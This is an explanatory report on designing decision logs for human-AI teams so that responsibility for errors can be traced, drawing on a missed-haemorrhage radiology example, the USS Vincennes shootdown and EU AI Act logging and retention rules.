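# Decision logging in human-AI teams: what to record so that responsibility for errors can be traced

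## What a decision log is and why responsibility is hard to trace without one

A decision log records, in time order, what an AI system, the people working with it, and the surrounding software and equipment did in reaching a particular decision. Hospitals and armed forces, among others, now make many decisions in which a machine proposes something and a person accepts or rejects it. When such a decision harms someone, an inquiry has to establish what the machine proposed, what the person saw and did, and when. Engineers usually keep some computer records, but mostly to find software faults rather than to trace responsibility.

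Researchers call the person and the machine together a human-AI team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, give the broad meaning as one or more humans and one or more AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. They sorted 53 experimental papers by the kind of team each had studied and found five distinct types, so the term is loose. On most accounts, a team differs from a person using a tool because its members are interdependent, meaning that one member's results depend on what another does. This interdependence also makes errors hard to trace. If the radiologist's decision depends partly on the software's output, an investigator cannot judge either of them alone.

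In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a detection tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the images and the tool's output and makes the diagnosis. The paper uses this case to show how many others have a role in the decision: a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer who watches for a decline in the model's performance, and the hospital that sets the protocols and runs the image archive.

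A military targeting cell, the staff who select and check targets for attack, works in a similar way. Software searches intelligence and nominates a person or building as a target, analysts check the nomination, and a commander authorises or refuses the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts this with an autonomous weapon, which selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. In the targeting cell, a false identification does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

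Both the detection tool and the targeting software are decision-support systems, which recommend, rank or flag while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it. An override occurs when the operator rejects or changes the recommendation. The override reason is the explanation the operator enters for doing so, either typed freely or picked from a menu.

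### Log, explanation and documentation

Suppose the detection tool gives a scan a 4% probability of haemorrhage, the radiologist clears the patient, and the patient turns out to have been bleeding. The decision log would record what happened and when. At 02:14, version 3.2 of the tool returned the score and highlighted nothing. At 02:16, the radiologist opened the images, with the score in a corner of the screen. At 02:17, the radiologist signed the report. An explanation would instead describe why the model arrived at 4%, for example with a map of the image regions that moved the score most. Documentation is what the vendor wrote about the tool's purpose, training data and test results before anyone used it on this patient.

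*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has one article on technical documentation, another on automatic logging, and a separate right for affected people to obtain an explanation of the system's role in a decision. People confuse the three because the word "transparency" covers all of them.

Documentation cannot replace a log because it describes a system in general. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls model cards and similar documents static because they summarise a model at its release. A model card might show that the vendor never tested the tool on children, which could matter a great deal to an inquiry, but it would not show which version was running at 02:14.

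Explanations have a different weakness, which is that the method that produces them may misdescribe the model. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for Britain's health service, therefore treats them as corroborating rather than conclusive evidence. Explanations can also mislead the operator. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. So if the tool showed the radiologist a reassuring heat map, that heat map belongs in the log, because a better explanation that an engineer computes six months later would not show what the radiologist saw at the time.

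The display state is what the operator had on the screen at a given moment, and it can differ from what the system held in memory. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, the automatic controls received the level of cooling water in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. Someone reading a log of only the system's internal data could conclude that the operators knew the water level, when they had to guess it.

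Engineers' traces tend to omit what authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which examines records left by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Such a trace can be complete for a developer and still be of little use to the person whose account or work the agent changed.

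Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, which is broader than a decision log. It covers a model's whole life and records technical events along with who approved each change, who waived a requirement and on what grounds. Each kind of record is incomplete without the other. In one of their scenarios, an assistant drafts clinicians' visit notes, and a hospital later notices that follow-up of abnormal test results has worsened. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the safety office needs to know which version was active at each visit and how often clinicians accepted its text with minimal edits. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments, such details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration settings, tracking tools and email threads.

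### Why responsibility blurs

In the missed haemorrhage, the 4% score came from a model that a vendor trained, and the image came from the hospital's scanner. Perhaps a different supplier designed the viewing software, and the hospital's IT staff decided where on the screen the score would appear. The radiologist signed the report. Each of these people can truthfully point to someone else's part in the error. The targeting cell has the same problem with more people involved, since a nomination may rest on data that another agency collected and on a threshold that an engineer set a year earlier. Blanchard and Bruun call this the problem of many hands, a term with a long history in the study of computing. They expect that the more a military relies on AI in the early phases of targeting, the harder it will be to see how the decision to use force came about.

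The signature is less informative than it looks, because it is the same whether the reviewer read carefully for ten minutes or clicked by reflex. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when other available evidence points the other way. Radiologists at every level of experience have shown it when reading mammograms with a faulty AI suggestion. A tool that highlights nothing can also lead a tired reader to look less hard. The extreme case is nominal review, in which a person approves a case without examining it at all. Blanchard and Bruun worry about operators who become passive approvers, especially where the software is meant to speed up decisions. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but the machine's recommendation in effect settles the matter.

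Investigators can ask the people involved, but a radiologist who now knows that the bleed was there cannot easily see the scan again as it looked at 02:16, and one who read sixty scans that night may not remember this one. People's judgement of their own part in an error is also unreliable. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants whose teammate was an AI assigned themselves more responsibility than those whose teammate was human, by 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first of four experiments and by about 10 in later ones. The experiments used imaginary situations and measured judgement, not recall, but they are a reason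 for investigators to treat an operator's confession as carefully as a denial.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, however much an investigator finds out. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions, although Matthias allows that nobody does in a pure accident. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible for the defect if the machine behaves differently. This division of responsibility fails when a machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias's example is a lift system that learns from traffic in an office tower and one day strands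 an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, the building's owner did not command it, and the programmer wrote a sound learning algorithm.

The lift example does not exactly fit a detection tool that the vendor freezes before release. But Matthias also argued that a neural network stores what it has learned in a form nobody can read, so even its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

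Matthias also considered having a human expert check the machine's diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this remedy because the cancer-detection system he was discussing was meant for places without an expert. The radiology department and the targeting cell do have experts, but their presence closes the responsibility gap only if they meet Matthias's two conditions, knowledge and control. An operator who had nine seconds per case, or whose screen left out the one fact that mattered, had neither, and only a record of how long the operator had and what the screen showed can establish that.

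Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the many replies to this idea into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but see little cause for concern, and those who are concerned. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs with the doubters. The objection most relevant to record-keeping is that too many people are responsible, not too few. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, proposes that anyone who helped to cause a harm and had a prior duty to guard against it must answer for it, in the sense of giving reasons and acknowledging a part in it. He borrows the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss it as bad luck, and the parents may demand an account from him. By the same test, the engineers, testers, interface designers and users of an AI system may all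 have to answer for what it does.

Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive, and other philosophers deny that the blameless driver is morally answerable at all. A defender of the responsibility gap could also reply that the theory changes the subject, since Matthias was asking whom society may justly blame, and an obligation to explain oneself is much lighter than blame. The dispute matters for log design because, if Kiener is right, a log that records only the operator and the model leaves out most of the people who owe an explanation.

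His notion of answering is close to accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. A log does not create that duty. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, argues that a visible trace can support accountability when it crosses an authority boundary and someone can question, correct or justify the resulting action. By that standard, even a perfect log is not enough if only the vendor can open it.

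### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, somebody usually gets blamed, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that it tends to be the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argued that the operator of a highly automated system similarly absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main cases were Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The operators made serious mistakes in both, but press coverage dwelt on those mistakes and gave much less room to the control-room design, the deferred maintenance or the known sensor fault that had led to them. American aviation rules reinforce the pattern by making the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, however little of the flying the pilot does.

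Elish limited her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, mostly American, and did not extend it to legal liability. She also gave the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, as a counterexample, because the press attributed its overdoses to a computer error. Two accidents and one counterexample are too few cases to show how common the pattern is.

Experiments give a mixed answer. Nyilasy and colleagues' results fit the crumple zone, and they trace the effect to a belief that the AI has less autonomy than a person. The main evidence against it comes from Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, who presented people with cases from driving, medicine and military decision-making and found that blame followed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. A third experiment complicates both. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans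 act as jurors in cases of harm from generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. The AI's share often moved to the user or to the victim, in somewhere between 27% and 73% of the affected judgements depending on the method of calculation. (The user in these cases was someone prompting an AI system, not a trained operator.)

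The studies may disagree partly because Nyilasy and colleagues left open who had erred, while Meier and colleagues described agents who had either kept to a norm or broken it. Perhaps people judge conduct when they can see it, and otherwise blame the human by default. This is a guess based on dissimilar experiments, but if it is right, people are more likely to blame the operator when there is no log.

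### Three uses that can conflict

People want a decision log for three purposes: to assign responsibility, to learn from the error and to compensate the victims.

Assigning responsibility means examining what each person knew and could have done at the time. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* describes what this involves after a strike that kills civilians. Such deaths are not always unlawful, so investigators must work out whether the users could reasonably have foreseen the harm and who had the job of preventing it. Their evidence includes operational logs of the moments before the attack.

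Learning from the error means looking for causes that would produce it again even if someone else were making the decision. The Just Security article warns that a search limited to individual war crimes will miss poor training, inadequate testing and overreliance on certain kinds of data.

Compensation requires less than either, because the victim only has to connect the loss to someone who can be made to pay. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. Matthias observed that where nobody is at fault, societies spread the cost through insurance and taxation.

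A log entry that helps a safety team can also be used to discipline the person who wrote it. Suppose a radiologist overrides the AI and gives the reason as "did not open the earlier scan, forty cases waiting". The safety team wants that information, but it is also an admission. A radiologist who expects a disciplinary panel to read the entry has a strong incentive to write "clinical judgement" instead.

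Compensation can be out of proportion to fault, even when fault is divided accurately. Suppose a patient suffers a loss of $100,000, the figure Nguyen and colleagues use, and a jury finds the patient 1% at fault because a log shows that they skipped a repeat scan. Under comparative negligence, the patient recovers $99,000. Under contributory negligence, the older American rule, they recover nothing. Joint and several liability can be similarly disproportionate for defendants, because a hospital found 1% at fault may have to pay the victim's full compensation if the other defendants cannot pay. This gives the hospital a financial reason not to record its own small failures, which are often the ones a safety team could most easily fix.

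## Listing the questions an accident inquiry will ask

Whoever designs a decision log has to choose its contents before knowing what the accident will be. Listing the questions an inquiry will ask, and checking that each could be answered from some entry, is safer than recording whatever the software already produces. The software's own records can include all of the model's outputs but nothing about what the radiologist saw. Checking the log against the list also shows which entries need to be added and which can probably be removed.

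Most of the questions are predictable, because courts and investigators apply legal tests that are much older than AI. The details vary between countries, but each test depends on particular facts about a particular party.

### The questions for each party

An operator's conduct usually falls under the law of negligence. A claimant has to prove that the operator owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person in that job would have done, and caused harm as a result. In the missed haemorrhage case, the court would ask what the radiologist knew when they signed the report at 02:17, what they could have found out in the time available, and whether signing was reasonable given both. Log designers can easily forget to record what the operator could have found out, because it concerns things the operator did not look at. If an earlier scan was one click away, the log should show that it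 was available and that nobody opened it.

The hospital can be liable in two ways. In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by putting one radiologist on a shift that needed two, skipping training on the tool, or setting a threshold that hid borderline scans. A record of one patient's case contains little evidence of such failures, so an inquiry will also need rosters, training records and the history of the settings.

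The main test for the developer is product liability, which concerns the product more than anyone's conduct. American law distinguishes between manufacturing defects, where the item departs from its design, design defects, where a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk, and failures to warn. Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The EU's revised directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The data supplier faces simpler questions, usually under negligence or contract, about whether the data was accurate and how old it was.

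The law of war adds two tests. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Many states read "feasible" as what was practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so an inquiry has to establish which checks were possible in the minutes or seconds left. The second test, command responsibility, makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. An honest misidentification is not normally a crime, so this test seldom applies to an accident, but any inquiry will ask what earlier warnings reached the commander and how the commander responded.

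| Party | Question | Legal test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What did the operator know when deciding? | Negligence; feasible precautions | Display state, recorded speech, alerts, all with times |
| Operator | What could the operator have learned in the time left? | Negligence; feasible precautions | Other information then available; time from first alert to decision |
| Operator | Was the choice reasonable? | Negligence; feasible precautions | Action taken, override reason, rules in force |
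| Commander or employer | Were there enough trained people for the pace of work? | Employer's own negligence | Rosters, qualifications, queue length, time per case |
| Commander or employer | Which rules and thresholds applied, and who set them? | Negligence; feasible precautions | Dated protocols, settings and approvals |
| Commander or employer | Had there been earlier warnings? | Negligence; command responsibility | Incident reports and the replies to them |
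| Developer | Did the system depart from its design, or was the design unsafe? | Product liability | Software version, inputs, outputs, faults, alternatives considered |
| Developer | Did users receive adequate warnings? | Product liability | Manuals, training material, on-screen messages |
| Data owner | Was the data accurate and recent? | Negligence or contract | Source, date and later corrections |
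| All | Would a different action have prevented the harm? | Causation | Full sequence of events, with expert judgement |

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with missiles seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

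The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed their details, but it did not identify aircraft types and was not AI in today's sense. Operators read the details and advised the captain, Will Rogers. The case is useful here because the machine's data and the operators' reports contradicted each other, and the ship had recorded much of the data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a small team conducted the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). They combined the ship's tapes with testimony to produce a timeline, which is the source for the main events below. Times without seconds are approximate, and distances are in nautical miles.

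| Time (GMT) | Airliner on the ship's tapes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military identification code; the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superior it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that this may be a commercial flight |
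| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Up to about this point Rogers has received correct altitudes; reports of a descent follow |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, over 12,300 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |
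| 06:55:16 | 7,800 feet | The aircraft is falling |

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation's findings, it concluded that only 20 to 30 seconds of that came after the first report of a descent. Rogers relied on his officers for the altitude because his own display stayed on the gunboats and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time.

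### What the ship recorded

The data tapes held the output of the radar, the command computers and the weapons control computers. Analysts could use them to reconstruct the button presses at most of the operators' consoles and the figures available on those consoles' small read-outs. The data, which they judged excellent, established that the airliner climbed continuously until the missile struck, sent only a civilian identification code, and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line. Before the analysis, the Pentagon had placed it as much as five miles outside the corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, a spokesman was backing away from that claim on the day tapes reached the analysts.

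The button presses also suggest how the airliner came to be linked with a fighter's code. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his equipment read identification codes stayed over the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and its code would have appeared on his read-out as if it came from the airliner. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had replied. Interviews alone would probably not have uncovered this possible explanation, since the supervisor seems not to have noticed that the zone had stayed behind.

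The record of speech was less complete. A 19-channel recorder taped the external radio circuits, and a portable machine taped the military distress frequency. The recordings have the crew warning the aircraft and giving its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, which matches the radar, so people in the same room as Rogers were reporting at 06:52 that the aircraft was climbing.

The Department of Defense list of taped circuits omits nets 15 and 16, the internal circuits that the combat team used to report to the captain and his officers. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, confirms that the ship did not record internal voice communications. The reports of a descent went out on those circuits, so no tape shows who first reported one, in what words, or exactly when.

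Analysts also could not extract data from the Aegis Display System, so the record was least complete for the people with the most authority. Investigators could not determine what the captain, the tactical action officer or the captain's air-warfare adviser had done at their consoles. The tapes held the tactical picture in the computers, but not which part of it these three officers had called up on their screens.

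### Why the crew reported a descent

The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who said he had called out a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. Three other crew members supported him. The ship's written account, sent more than nine hours later, still described a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots.

An air controller remembered the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet when the missile hit. The airliner did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after impact, so he apparently remembered a true figure and attached it to the wrong moment. This convincingly explains some of the later testimony, but not the reports that reached Rogers before he fired.

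Fogarty offered several possible explanations for those. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his read-out. Fogarty also drew on Navy medical experts to suggest that stress had led the coordinator to unconsciously distort the data to fit an attack he already expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". But a draft by the medical team, which Rogers later published, calls it highly implausible that five or more people at separate displays would share the same distortion. That objection assumes they formed their views separately, which Crowe noted was unclear. If the others had heard the coordinator and believed him, his mistake alone would be enough to explain theirs.

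Fogarty had written only that stress "may have played a major role". Roberts recounts that five psychologists, relying on Fogarty's report and its endorsements, told Congress that failings of judgement under stress had clearly contributed, and that Congress then funded a research programme on the subject. The discrepancy itself remained unexplained.

Rogers had a different explanation, which Dotterway (1992) set out and defended in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis recognised the duplicate and kept 4131 without alerting anyone. The number 4474 then reappeared in the ship's system as the track number of an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, somebody typed in the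 number and got the A-6's figures.

The tapes partly support this account. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and the read-out would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. At least two of the crew remembered speeds of 445 to 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet at a range of 25 miles, when the airliner was at 8,400 feet. An operator who glanced at the A-6 and then back at the airliner would have seen an apparent drop of about 2,000 feet.

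The timing fits less well. The system dropped 4474 forty seconds after that call-up, so the number was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. According to Fogarty, Rogers was still receiving correct altitudes until then, and the coordinator's calls came afterwards. The timeline also lists no other call-up of 4474 after the number was reassigned. The captain, the tactical action officer or the adviser might have made one that the timeline doesn't show, because their console data is missing.

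Neither side's formal test settles the question. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", meaning two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but Rogers was describing the reuse of 4474. Dotterway showed that removing the 4474 reading strengthens the correlation between altitude and range from −0.293 to −0.997. This confirms that the reading came from another aircraft, as its distance of 110 miles already showed, but does not show that anyone passed the reading to the captain.

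The track-number hypothesis may explain the wrong speeds and some of the early confusion, but it is unproven for the reports just before the firing. A recording of net 15 might have settled the question. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) still presents the hypothesis as fact and gives the wording of the reply to Rogers. Many readers will accept this account because Cox wrote it as director of the Navy's history office.

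### The finding of no culpable conduct

Fogarty concluded that no negligent or culpable conduct by US naval personnel had caused the loss, and Crowe agreed. They judged Rogers on what he had been told and how much time he had, much as a negligence court would, and by that standard the finding about him is defensible. Fogarty added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's information alone, so the case is roughly the reverse of automation bias.

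The air-warfare adviser, the officer Rogers trusted to assess the threat, is more open to criticism when an inquiry asks what people could have known. General George Crist, head of Central Command, wrote that this officer made no attempt to confirm the reports of a descent, although a quick look at the read-out in front of him would have shown a climb. Crist thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warning. No tape can resolve that disagreement, because it concerns what Rogers would have done if he had been told the aircraft was climbing. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings and, in a memorandum released with another copy of the Department of Defense report, told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of someone whose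 name is missing from the published text.

Better information was also available on another ship, USS Sides. Its captain had judged the aircraft to be no threat. By Cox's account, he thought it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

The employer's questions concern how Rogers had organised his team. He had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat, which left an inexperienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator, the post that should have provided a second check. The tapes show this coordinator pressing "Engage" four times while his console asked him to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The adviser also had to report both battles by radio, and Fogarty found that this weakened his ability to assess the aircraft for himself. Crist accepted that Rogers could not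 reasonably have foreseen how the arrangement would work under stress. Rogers's superiors also bore responsibility for preparation, since the ship had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the region.

Fogarty wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed". In a product liability case, this would be a defence to a claim of manufacturing defect, but the design could still be challenged. He recommended design changes, including an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification zone follow the selected aircraft. No court examined the design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the government and the makers of Aegis because American law shields combat activities from such suits. The US government paid the families $61.8 million in a 1996 settlement without admitting liability.

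The data owner in this case was largely the Navy. The task force had first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown, and Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. Standing instructions were also to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a default that Crist later ordered his staff to correct.

The most serious criticism is about events before the airliner took off. Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters in pursuit of the boats, which according to Cox broke standing orders. The superior who gave permission to open fire did not know where the ship was. Crowe listed the gun battle among the problems Rogers could not control, but other naval officers, including commanders at the scene, believed that Rogers's aggressive handling of his ship had created the emergency he faced. Roberts also reports two journalists' complaint that the investigators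 never interviewed some key witnesses, including the surface-warfare commander in Bahrain.

If the critics are right, the captain was partly responsible for the shortage of time that excuses the decision to fire. An inquiry cannot test that charge with the second-by-second timeline, because it begins when radar detected the airliner, four minutes after the ship had opened fire on the boats. A hospital log that begins when the detection tool returns its score has the same weakness. It would show that the radiologist had one minute for the scan, but not who decided that one radiologist should read sixty scans that night.

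## Checking what the law already requires to be recorded

Investigators need to know what the operator saw and whether the operator rejected the machine's advice, but few laws clearly require a record of either. The law does set some of the fields a log must include and how long they must be kept. These requirements differ greatly between European hospitals, American hospitals and armed forces.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

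The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the missed haemorrhage case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

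The logging rule is short. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to spot risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider to monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use. The article leaves open which events those are, except for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. For that, the log must contain at least:

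- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

A log that follows this list documents false matches better than missed ones. If a wanted person walks past the camera and the software finds no match, the list does not require anyone to keep the image. The missed haemorrhage was the same kind of error, since the tool highlighted nothing. The log must also identify the people who checked a match, but it need not record what each of them saw or whether they disagreed.

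The European Commission's text of *Article 14* forbids the deployer to act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law. The logging rule defines the verifiers by referring to the two-person check, so it is unclear whom the log must name when that check is not required.

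### Whether the article covers overrides and display states

A lawyer could argue that Article 12 already requires overrides to be logged. The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must monitor the system in use, and logs must record events relevant to that monitoring. On this argument, an override is a relevant event because a hospital can hardly tell whether its radiologists rely too much on a tool without knowing how often they reject its advice.

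The argument that logs must record overrides has two weak points. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system but does not mention recording overrides. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. A provider whose instructions never mention overrides can reasonably argue that its log can omit them.

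How the operator rejects the advice also matters. The tool can easily record a click on "reject", but the AI system has nothing to record if the radiologist ignores the 4% score and dictates a contrary report in the hospital's reporting software. The display state is even harder to bring under Article 12 when another supplier's viewer controls where the score appears, because the duty applies only to the AI system. Article 12 therefore probably covers some overrides but not most display states. No court has yet ruled on either.

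aai-institute's *Record-keeping* says that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and that engineers should work this out from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, is more specific. Its general list of fields includes the user's identity, the time of each action, the model's version and settings, the inputs and the outputs, but not what the user saw. For a system that helps to decide promotions, the guide suggests recording the final decision and its justification, which would capture most overrides.

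Some compliance tools treat optional log fields as compulsory. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies what is missing. The software lists an operator's ID as a mandatory log field, although Article 12 requires the log to identify people only in the biometric case. Recording the operator's ID is good practice, but a hospital that relies on such a checklist could wrongly assume that any lawful product will record it. As part of human oversight, the software also checks whether operators can override the system, but its mandatory log fields do not include overrides. A hospital that wants overrides and display states logged should therefore require them in the purchase contract.

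### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

The six-month minimum is short for medicine. A missed haemorrhage usually causes symptoms within days, but a missed tumour may take more than a year, and by then a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them. The patient's lawyer could argue that six months never suited the purpose of a cancer-detection tool, and might win damages, but could not recover the deleted log.

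Each duty also covers only the logs under that party's control. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers and the hospital runs the viewer, each may hold only part of the sequence and delete it on a different date. Longer supply chains make this worse. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the system's provider depends on the model's maker for technical information, and that gaps in this information can prevent the provider from collecting the evidence of compliance that the Act requires.

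### The postponed dates

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the second date covers medical devices, so it applies to the haemorrhage tool.

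Many tools will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption covers the whole model line, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before August 2028 can keep selling identical units without meeting Article 12. A hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an old design in 2029 that doesn't keep the logs Article 12 requires. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

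The amendment also lets the European Commission limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for regulated products where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep any logs a device generated, even if the Commission relaxed the vendor's duty to generate them.

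### The unfinished logging standards

Engineers will look for the missing detail in technical standards. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The standard had reached only the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The European version is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, according to its catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards), but the international text could appear well before that.

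A second standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 12 directly into requirements. If the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The standard would remain voluntary, because a provider could prove compliance another way. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft that European standards bodies circulated for comment in May, relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and has no legal effect yet.

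The draft's headings follow the Act closely, covering events that point to hazards, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, monitoring by the deployer, and the four biometric items. None is specifically about overrides or displays, although a provider could include either among the events that point to hazards. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as designed for use with a risk management system, so that standard also leaves much to the provider's judgement. If a provider's risk assessment overlooks automation bias, its log may well omit the events that would reveal it.

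### American hospitals and the six-year claim

In the United States, logging duties in health care come from privacy law and already apply. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in any system that holds electronic patient information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs. These requirements are meant to catch staff who read patient records without authorization, and they don't specify which fields a log must contain. A log showing that the radiologist opened the scan at 02:16 could satisfy them without including the AI's score.

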